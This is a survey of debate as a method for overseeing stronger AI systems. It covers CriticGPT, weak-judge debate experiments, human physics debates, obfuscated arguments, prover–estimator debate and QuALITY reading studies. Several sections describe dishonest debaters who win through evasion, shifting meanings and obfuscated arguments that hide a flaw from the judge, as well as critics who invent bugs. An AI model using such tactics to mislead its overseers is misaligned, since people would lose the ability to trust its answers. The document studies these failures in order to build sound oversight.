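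In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) went beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews computer code. Contractors rated several critiques of the same program, and a second model learned to predict those ratings. CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly, without competing against an opponent.

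In one example, a program should open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a path in another folder whose name starts the same way, such as "/safedir2/notes", would also pass. A reader may not think of this, but anyone can confirm it by trying that path, as with the checkable counterexample in the table.

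On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the human reviewers. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference in bugs caught mostly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in their specialist knowledge, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

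CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can mislead a reviewer. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs but also more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The training data shows why it matters whether a judge can check a critique. In most cases, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert a subtle bug into a program and describe it before rating critiques of that program, so the contractors knew of at least one real flaw and could see which critiques had found it. On unmodified programs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and training on those ratings produced worse critics. A judge in a real debate will usually face this difficulty, because nobody has planted a known error in the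 answer.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps a model judge a stronger model's answers. The proposer solved a problem, and the critic read the solution and declared whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The single-player baseline left out the critic.

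Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Both have reliable answer keys, so they could check the judge's verdicts. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic, unlike the players in the MNIST game, could not help by revealing hidden material.

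They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for right answers combines the fraction of the judge's approvals that were right with the fraction of right answers it approved. The F1 score for wrong answers does the same for its rejections. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. For example, if 60.8% of answers were right, a judge that approved every answer would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

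| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over single-player baseline (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
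| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant. The two small differences are not, and the data make a true gain of more than about three to five points unlikely for those pairs.

The judge improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. With the larger Qwen models, it accepted a wrong answer on 8.7% of all problems, down from 16.0%. About a quarter of the proposer's solutions were wrong, so the judge went from accepting roughly three in five of them to one in three. The drop was 10.0 percentage points for the Gemini pair and 9.2 for the Opus pair, while rejections of right answers changed little.

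One programming problem asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. With three nodes, for example, the root's subtree has size 3 and its two children's subtrees have size 1 each, which gives 5. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate Elasky and colleagues describe, the critic argued from the smallest possible total, and the judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, a case neither debater had tested. The judge rejected the program because it would have accepted this impossible total.

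A second proposer did not help the judge the way the critic did. On the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent proposers, each defending its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger models and reduced macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller ones.

### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help the judge. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

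Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The judges in these two pairs also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. In the cases they judged correctly, the gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 82% in the single-player baseline to 31% in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 67% to 53%. The other three judges checked in at least 88% of such cases with or without a critic.

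On another programming problem, the gpt-oss judge failed to act on a valid objection. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic said so, although it misstated what the program would print. In terms of the payoff table, the critic had found a counterexample. The judge did not check it, claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

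The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed together, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The figures for checking come from one model, Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and labelled the judges' behaviour. Elasky and colleagues did not compare its labels with human ones.

Some evidence also suggests that judges who appeared to check the critic were often following it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report judges' recall in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post that they rewrote in June 2026. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, it was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is expected, because critics make more mistakes on problems that are also hard for the judge. But the post concludes that much of the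 benefit probably comes from the critic's better classifications and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" them.

When a judge copies the critic, the training reward is only as reliable as the critic. The critics in this experiment had no reward for misleading the judge, so following them was usually a good idea, but it would be riskier with a critic that had learned to win by any available means.

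The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen debaters with a simpler prompt, with a judge as large as the debaters, and with both changes:

| Judge and prompt | Single-player baseline | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
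| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores barely change, while the baseline rises by almost 13 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at assessing a solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. The rest of the table fits their explanation that the critic has less to add as the judge's ability approaches the critic's.

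The post also adds competition mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of models and task, and reports that debate beat the single-player baseline on five. One of the new gains is for gpt-oss as judge, whose macro-F1 rose from 0.682 in the baseline to 0.746 in debate. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no defence or critic, so here debate mostly undid the harm caused by the proposer's one-sided defence. The larger Qwen judge did benefit from the critic in mathematics, scoring 0.690 in debate compared with 0.641 with the solution alone.

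A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges score higher on it when they approve and reject in more balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus, so the gains do not depend on the choice of measure.

### Rebuttals and invented objections

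The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. For the three pairs that gained, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This suggests a shorter procedure for labelling answers, in which the critic comments once and the judge decides.

This is compatible with the payoff table, where the proposer's rebuttal stops the critic from profiting from false objections. These critics objected to right answers in only 0.8% to 1.7% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming problems, so a rebuttal had little to correct. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to accept invented objections to code, because a judge that can't run a program may believe a false account of what it does. A false claim about a puzzle's rule has to fit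 several worked examples that the judge can see.

In one case, the critic went through a correct program step by step but left out a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated its account. That critic had simply made a mistake, but a reward for winning could encourage such objections if they persuaded the judge. Rebuttals might then matter more than they did in this experiment, which Elasky and colleagues say can't measure what rebuttals would add to training.

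### A critic that is free to agree

The debate format was more cooperative than the 2018 game. The prompt for the programming problems calls the exchange a "collaborative" review and tells the critic to agree with a reasonable solution. The critic also writes out its reasoning before it takes a side, and both debaters and the judge can read it. This shares some of the critic's internal trace, but the proposer gets no special tool for examining the critic, and no one sees the critic's activations. Elasky and colleagues did not test a version in which the reasoning stayed private, so we can't tell from the results how much sharing it helped. A critic in training would also have a reason to write whatever the judge found persuasive.

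The commenter objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an extra processing step, and argued that scalable oversight research should test debaters with opposing goals. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial. They had let the critic agree so that the comparison with the single-player baseline was fair, since neither format then forces a model to defend a position it thinks is wrong.

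Part of the benefit comes from leaving the critic free to agree with the solution. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it often rejected right answers to puzzles it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33.3 percentage points and its acceptance of wrong answers by 8.5. The critic therefore helped this judge largely by endorsing good solutions, and under the zero-sum rule it would lose reward each time it did so.

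The experiment did not train any of these models, so it doesn't show whether rewarding critics for winning would lead them to find more real flaws or invent more false ones. Elasky and colleagues hope to train debaters under the zero-sum rule and under a mixed rule. Under the mixed rule, one debater would gain and the other would lose when they disagreed. When they agreed, both would lose if they were wrong and receive nothing if they were right.

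## Arguments too complex to check, and prover–estimator debate

A critic can sometimes know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they tested debate with people in place of AI systems.

### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge without the debaters' expertise chose between the answers. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

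The researchers looked for questions that the debaters understood well but attentive judges often got wrong, and avoided questions that a single insight would settle. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

The goal was for judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Early debates used free text, and paid online workers judged them. Barnes and colleagues then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

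The dishonest debaters often won by being evasive. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a different one. Honest debaters also did worse when their opponent chose how to break the problem down and they could only attack that approach.

Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debates a stricter structure. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This resembles the prime-counting game, in which the debaters narrow a large disagreement to something the judge can check.

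Physics claims in ordinary English are less precise than counts of primes, and dishonest debaters took advantage of this. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

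Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the time of an earlier statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to overflow if the copy answers "only the ice", or the claim about displacement if it answers "the ice and the air". If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

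This is easy with a language model, but nobody can copy a human debater. One substitute was to send a teammate out of the room and have them answer after reading only the early part of the debate. Another was to return to the ambiguous statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list other problems and the rules they introduced to fix them:

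| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| True claims add up to a misleading argument | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| An overconfident probability usually beats an accurate one | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
| Judges are careless | Judges must pass a test of attention and reasoning |

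The third problem is overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, for example, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes makes the honest figure the better choice on average.

### Obfuscated arguments

These changes did not solve the problem of large arguments with hidden flaws. Under the 2019 rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with an argument so large that neither side knew where its flaw was.

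Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of one hundred plausible steps. The answer follows only if every step is true. Ninety-nine are true and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that the answer is wrong because he worked it out by another method, but this doesn't help him find the false step. The judge has time to check one step. (A real argument of this kind would have far more steps, too many for the debaters to check one by one. A hundred keeps the arithmetic simple.)

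Barnes and Christiano illustrate such an obfuscated argument with RSA-2048, a large number that is known not to be prime, though nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater can prove that a factor exists but can't say which claim is false. If they could reliably tell, they could use that ability to factor the number.

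They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that had no such obvious giveaway.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true. She then argues for two claims:

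1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because $F$ is false. Alice can divide each claim again in a similar way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which only one is false, and she doesn't need to know which.

Honest arguments could look much the same to a judge. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. Where the debaters disagreed most, one gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

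The evidence is a set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often people or models would find such arguments. A reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was "Not systematically".

### Why a fixed rule fails

The judge needs some rule for a debate in which Bob says that the argument contains a flaw but can't locate it. One possible rule is to accept the argument unless Bob names a false step. Bob's best option is then to pick a step at random for the judge to check, which gives him a 1% chance of winning. The opposite rule is to reject the argument whenever Bob says that it contains a flaw somewhere. The table shows Alice's average reward if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0:

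| Rule | False answer, one hidden false step | Right answer, all steps true |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless Bob names a false step | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reject if Bob says there is a flaw | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, Alice gets almost as much reward for a false answer as for a right one. Training therefore does little to push her toward the right answer, and it may push her toward the obfuscated argument if that is easier to produce.

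Under the second rule, Bob can defeat any long argument by repeating the same vague objection, so Alice will learn to avoid right answers that need long arguments and give answers she can defend briefly, even if they are wrong. Giving her half the reward in both cases wouldn't help either, because she would earn the same for a false answer as for a right one.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that developers may be able to trust only two sorts of long argument. The first is short enough for a search to find a flaw with the computation available in training. The second is robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments of neither sort.

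### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to require Alice to write arguments that Bob can check in full. In the doubly-efficient debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes the complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob reads all of it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules only on that step. If Alice drafts a long contract, for example, Bob reads every clause, but the human judge may see only a few sentences.

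The honest debater needs only limited computing power, unlike in the 2018 theorem. For an argument of $T$ steps, its work grows in proportion to $T\log T$, only somewhat more than carrying out the argument once.

In the hundred-step example, Alice would have to keep breaking down any step Bob couldn't check, until he could predict what a careful person would say about each part. He could then go through the parts and find the false one. This requires both debaters to predict human judgements very accurately.

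People may also disagree about a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate; otherwise Bob wins.

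Small errors in such estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore requires that if every human probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements in a disputed debate then grows with $K^2$ and does not depend on the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires millions of judgements of one disputed step, so the result describes how the number of judgements grows, but the number itself is impractical.

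The larger difficulty is having to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long to produce in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The 2018 game avoided this by letting the debaters expand only the part in dispute, which also makes obfuscation possible.

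*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a different change to the doubly-efficient approach. It keeps access to human judgements but replaces the two opposing debaters with a single prover.

### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that expand only part of an argument, but they give the critic a different job. Alice, the prover, divides up the claim and chooses which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The game works as follows:

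1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A computer draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true.
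4. Alice earns a reward if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses reward if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the players repeat steps 2 to 5.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice's reward now depends on the difference between the judge's decision and Bob's probability.

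The game is zero-sum. With $k$ levels left before the judge decides, her reward for a round is

$$R_k=\rho^{-k}\,s\,(v-\hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability Bob assigned to the current claim. $v$ is 1 if the computer's draw makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't; in the last round, the judge decides which. Alice's prediction $s$ is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Each round counts $\rho$ (rho) times as much as the one before. The reward in step 1 is the smallest, at $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ for a debate with $d$ levels of division.

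To gain from Bob's uncertainty, Alice has to know whether one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If neither player knows where a flaw is, Bob can spread his doubt over all the places it might be, and Alice has no reliable way to exploit his estimates.

### The hundred steps under the new rules

Suppose Alice divides her hundred-step argument into ten groups of ten steps, then divides one group into its individual steps. There are two levels of division, and the developer sets $\rho$ to 10. The reward in step 1 is therefore 0.001.

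Alice says that the false answer is true. Bob gives it a probability of zero, so she earns nothing in step 1. He then says that exactly one of the ten groups contains a false step and that each group is equally likely to contain it, so each has a 90% chance of being sound. Every combination the computer can draw contains a bad group, so the result is always "false". This matches Bob's zero, so Alice earns nothing here either.

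Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of groups. If he had treated the groups as independent, the computer would have drawn ten sound groups about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. That would contradict his earlier estimate of zero, and Alice could earn a reward by saying it was too low.

Alice now chooses a group. Bob says there is a 90% chance that all ten of its steps are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false. These estimates agree on average with the 90% he gave the group, so Alice again has nothing to gain. They also imply that each step has a 99% chance of being true.

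Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she earns 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since she can't tell which step is false, her average reward is

$$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0.$$

Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero. Under the rule that an argument stands unless Bob finds its flaw, the same argument earned her 0.99. If she had admitted that the answer was false, she would have matched Bob's zero and earned 0.001. The right answer therefore earns her slightly more than the false one, even though Bob never finds the false step.

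If Alice secretly knew which step was false, she could earn more by always choosing a different one, saying that 99% was too low, and collecting 0.01. But in the theorem, Bob can consult Alice's strategy while working out his probabilities. If he sees that she always picks true steps, he can raise his probabilities for the steps she would choose and move his doubt to the others. The theorem guarantees that Bob has a strategy that keeps her average advantage small and needs only a limited amount of computation.

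### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose instead that the answer is right, all hundred steps are true, and Alice knows it. If Bob agrees, he gives every claim a probability of 1 and Alice earns only the 0.001 from step 1. If he denies it and gives the same probabilities as before, Alice can choose any step, say that 99% is too low, and earn 0.01 when the judge confirms it, so Bob loses less by agreeing.

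The result changes if the developer sets $\rho$ to 2 in order to make the reward for right answers larger:

| Value of $\rho$ | Bob's loss if he agrees | Bob's loss if he denies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

With $\rho=2$, Bob does better by denying a sound argument. He only has to doubt each step a little for the whole argument to fail, and the judge's check of a single step barely reduces his reward.

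This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. A division of a claim into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim's value is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the claim's value changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated. When a claim needs all ten groups to be sound, $\rho$ must be at least 10, because making one randomly chosen group false makes each group wrong only 10% of the time but makes the claim false every time.

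A claim that rests on overlapping evidence can be more stable. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. If two of the eight, chosen at random each time, are wrong, then each is wrong a quarter of the time and the claim fails every time, so $\rho=4$. With hundreds of studies split in the same proportion, $\rho$ would still be about 4, whereas for a claim that needs every study to be right, $\rho$ would grow with the number of studies.

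The protocol therefore excludes right answers whose only arguments are unstable, such as long chains of reasoning in which one wrong step invalidates the conclusion. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those with Lean, a program for verifying formal proofs, and using debate for less precise claims. Alice needs only one stable way to divide a claim into subclaims, so training could teach her to look for one. For example, a programmer might support a piece of code with many overlapping tests, so that the case for it doesn't depend on any one of them.

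Stability affects whether Alice can earn reward for a right answer, but her reward for a wrong answer is limited whether or not her argument is stable. For unstable arguments, the protocol in effect applies the second of the two fixed rules and rejects true and false ones alike. Rejecting true arguments is safer than accepting false ones, but it still teaches Alice to avoid some right answers.

Stability also determines how many debates the protocol needs. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, he would find a single flaw among $q^d$ possible places about once in $q^d$ debates, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per division. Prover–estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates for a useful training signal. In the hundred-step example, $q$ and $\rho$ are both 10, so both methods need about 100 debates. If each division into ten had been stable with $\rho=2$, prover–estimator debate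 would have needed about 4.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem shows that if the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, she can earn an average reward of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward below $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times her rate of correct answers, plus a small error. Alice therefore earns most by answering correctly.

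The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. In such an equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, provided that stability and her ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. With the values from the hundred-step example, a guarantee of 95% accuracy would allow each of these to fail on only one question in 100,000.

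To show that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives every combination the same probability. They look for a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, adjust them to remove her advantage, and repeat. They prove that this ends after a limited number of adjustments. But nobody could run the procedure, because every adjustment requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not whether training can find him.

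The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, because he must give a probability to every combination of subclaims. This factor is 64 when Alice divides each claim into two subclaims and about a billion when she divides it into ten. Dividing all hundred steps at once would make it $2^{300}$, so the method needs small divisions over several rounds.

The first preprint's definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. The theorem still concerns average rewards, so a single debate may reward the wrong player. Bob also no longer has to explain what is wrong with an answer. This protects him from obfuscation, but it removes the exchange of arguments in the 2018 game and the chance that he will point out something the judge would have missed.

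Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. They also suggest taking Bob's probabilities from those a language model assigns to its possible next words, or from repeated samples of its answers.

### Small models trained on the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models this way, using questions from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover divided the claim into parts, and the estimator gave a probability for each. At the end, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

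Most of the experiments used separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, as prover and estimator. Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. The estimator's reward for each subclaim was

$$-(y-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is its probability and $y$ is 1 if the stronger model judged the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The prover earned reward for choosing subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for divisions that led to correct final answers. Following the theory's advice, they updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover, using GRPO, in every fifth.

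Neither player learned much. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed its behaviour. With the two larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's scores kept fluctuating.

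One debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level. An estimator that always says 0.5 gets a reward of −0.25 whether a subclaim is true or false, so it avoids large losses without learning anything about the passage.

The abstract reports that the players converged to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". The results are better evidence of collapse than of exploitation. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have earned more reward and moved away from the original model, but this one did neither. The smallest prover was updated once every five iterations, with a limit of 100 iterations, so it received at most about 20 updates. The eight-billion-parameter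 run took four days for 120 iterations, which would allow about 24 updates.

The game also differed from the one in the theorem, because the estimator learned from the stronger model's labels instead of simply losing whatever the prover gained. The prover couldn't divide claims coherently, so there is little reason to think it could answer its own subclaims or that its arguments were stable. The debates were shallow, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits and say their results do not refute the framework, though they describe the failures as structural and not due to scale. Their experiments can't rule out scale as the cause, because the largest model had eight billion parameters and was trained only briefly.

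The results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the theorem is right or whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They do show that rewards modelled on the theory were not enough for these small models to learn the game. Guan and Hou propose to make the judge's labels reliable first, then train the estimator on coherent subclaims before pairing it with a prover that is also learning, and only then test the pair on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

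## The first trained debaters, on reading comprehension

QuALITY, the reading test that was too hard for Guan and Hou's small models, had been common in debate research since 2022. Anthropic trained language models to win debates on it in 2023, and researchers at New York University did the same in 2024.

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, most of them science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the hard questions, they gave five people 40 seconds each, for every question, to search the text for the answer. The hard subset consists of the questions that most of these people got wrong, about half the total. Groups of readers with unlimited time answered 89.1% of the hard subset correctly by majority vote.

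For a debate, experimenters usually keep two of the four answers, the right one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater. Both debaters read the whole story, but in most versions the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software checks each quotation against the story and shows the judge whether it is genuine.

In one of Anthropic's debates, the question is whether a character named Dan took another, named Blote, to a time machine factory or a prison. The first debater argues for the factory, quoting Dan finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and Blote admiring what he takes for an assembly area. These quotations are genuine, but the correct answer is the prison. The second debater quotes Dan saying "This is where they do time" as they pass through a barred door. The software marked quotations as unverified even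 for harmless copying errors, and it marked this one as unverified, so the debater with the wrong answer had the better-verified evidence.

In the 2018 game, debaters choose their own answers and both can tell the truth, but here one of them always has to defend a false answer. Bowman (2023) defended this choice in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the work at Anthropic and New York University. He argued that a developer can't assume a model will pick the side its evidence best supports, so debate should resemble a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. Assigned sides also make scoring simple, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. But they mean the reward teaches the model only how to argue for the answer it receives, not how to choose one.

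### Debates before training

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for both answers and gave human judges 90 seconds with the story. Quoted passages helped the judges, but the arguments had no clear effect. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were slightly less accurate with the arguments than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

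Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story at all. Debate worked better than a single consultant defending an assigned answer when the debaters were human, most of them from New York University's debate team, but not when the debater was GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results from models by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive one.

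| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
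| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate helped most when the judge lacked the text. The studies differ in other ways too (Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop), but a broader comparison, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern across nine tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate made the judge more accurate than answering alone. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it gave a small advantage or none.

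Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive. This was encouraging for training, which makes debaters more persuasive. But the study chose the best of 16 drafts, which does not change a model's weights, so it did not test the effect of training.

### Anthropic's debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the first attempt to train language models as debaters. Both debaters were the same fine-tuned version of Claude 2. Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to respond to their opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's.

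The judge, another version of Claude 2, read both arguments and gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a language model turns into a probability. The difference between the logits became the reward:

$$r_A=\ell_A-\ell_B,\qquad r_B=\ell_B-\ell_A$$

For example, if the judge's logits were 2.0 for answer A and 0.5 for answer B, the debater arguing for A would receive +1.5 and its opponent −1.5. A difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 82% for A. Radhakrishnan first added a second reward from a model that scores general text quality, but later found that the debaters learned much the same without it.

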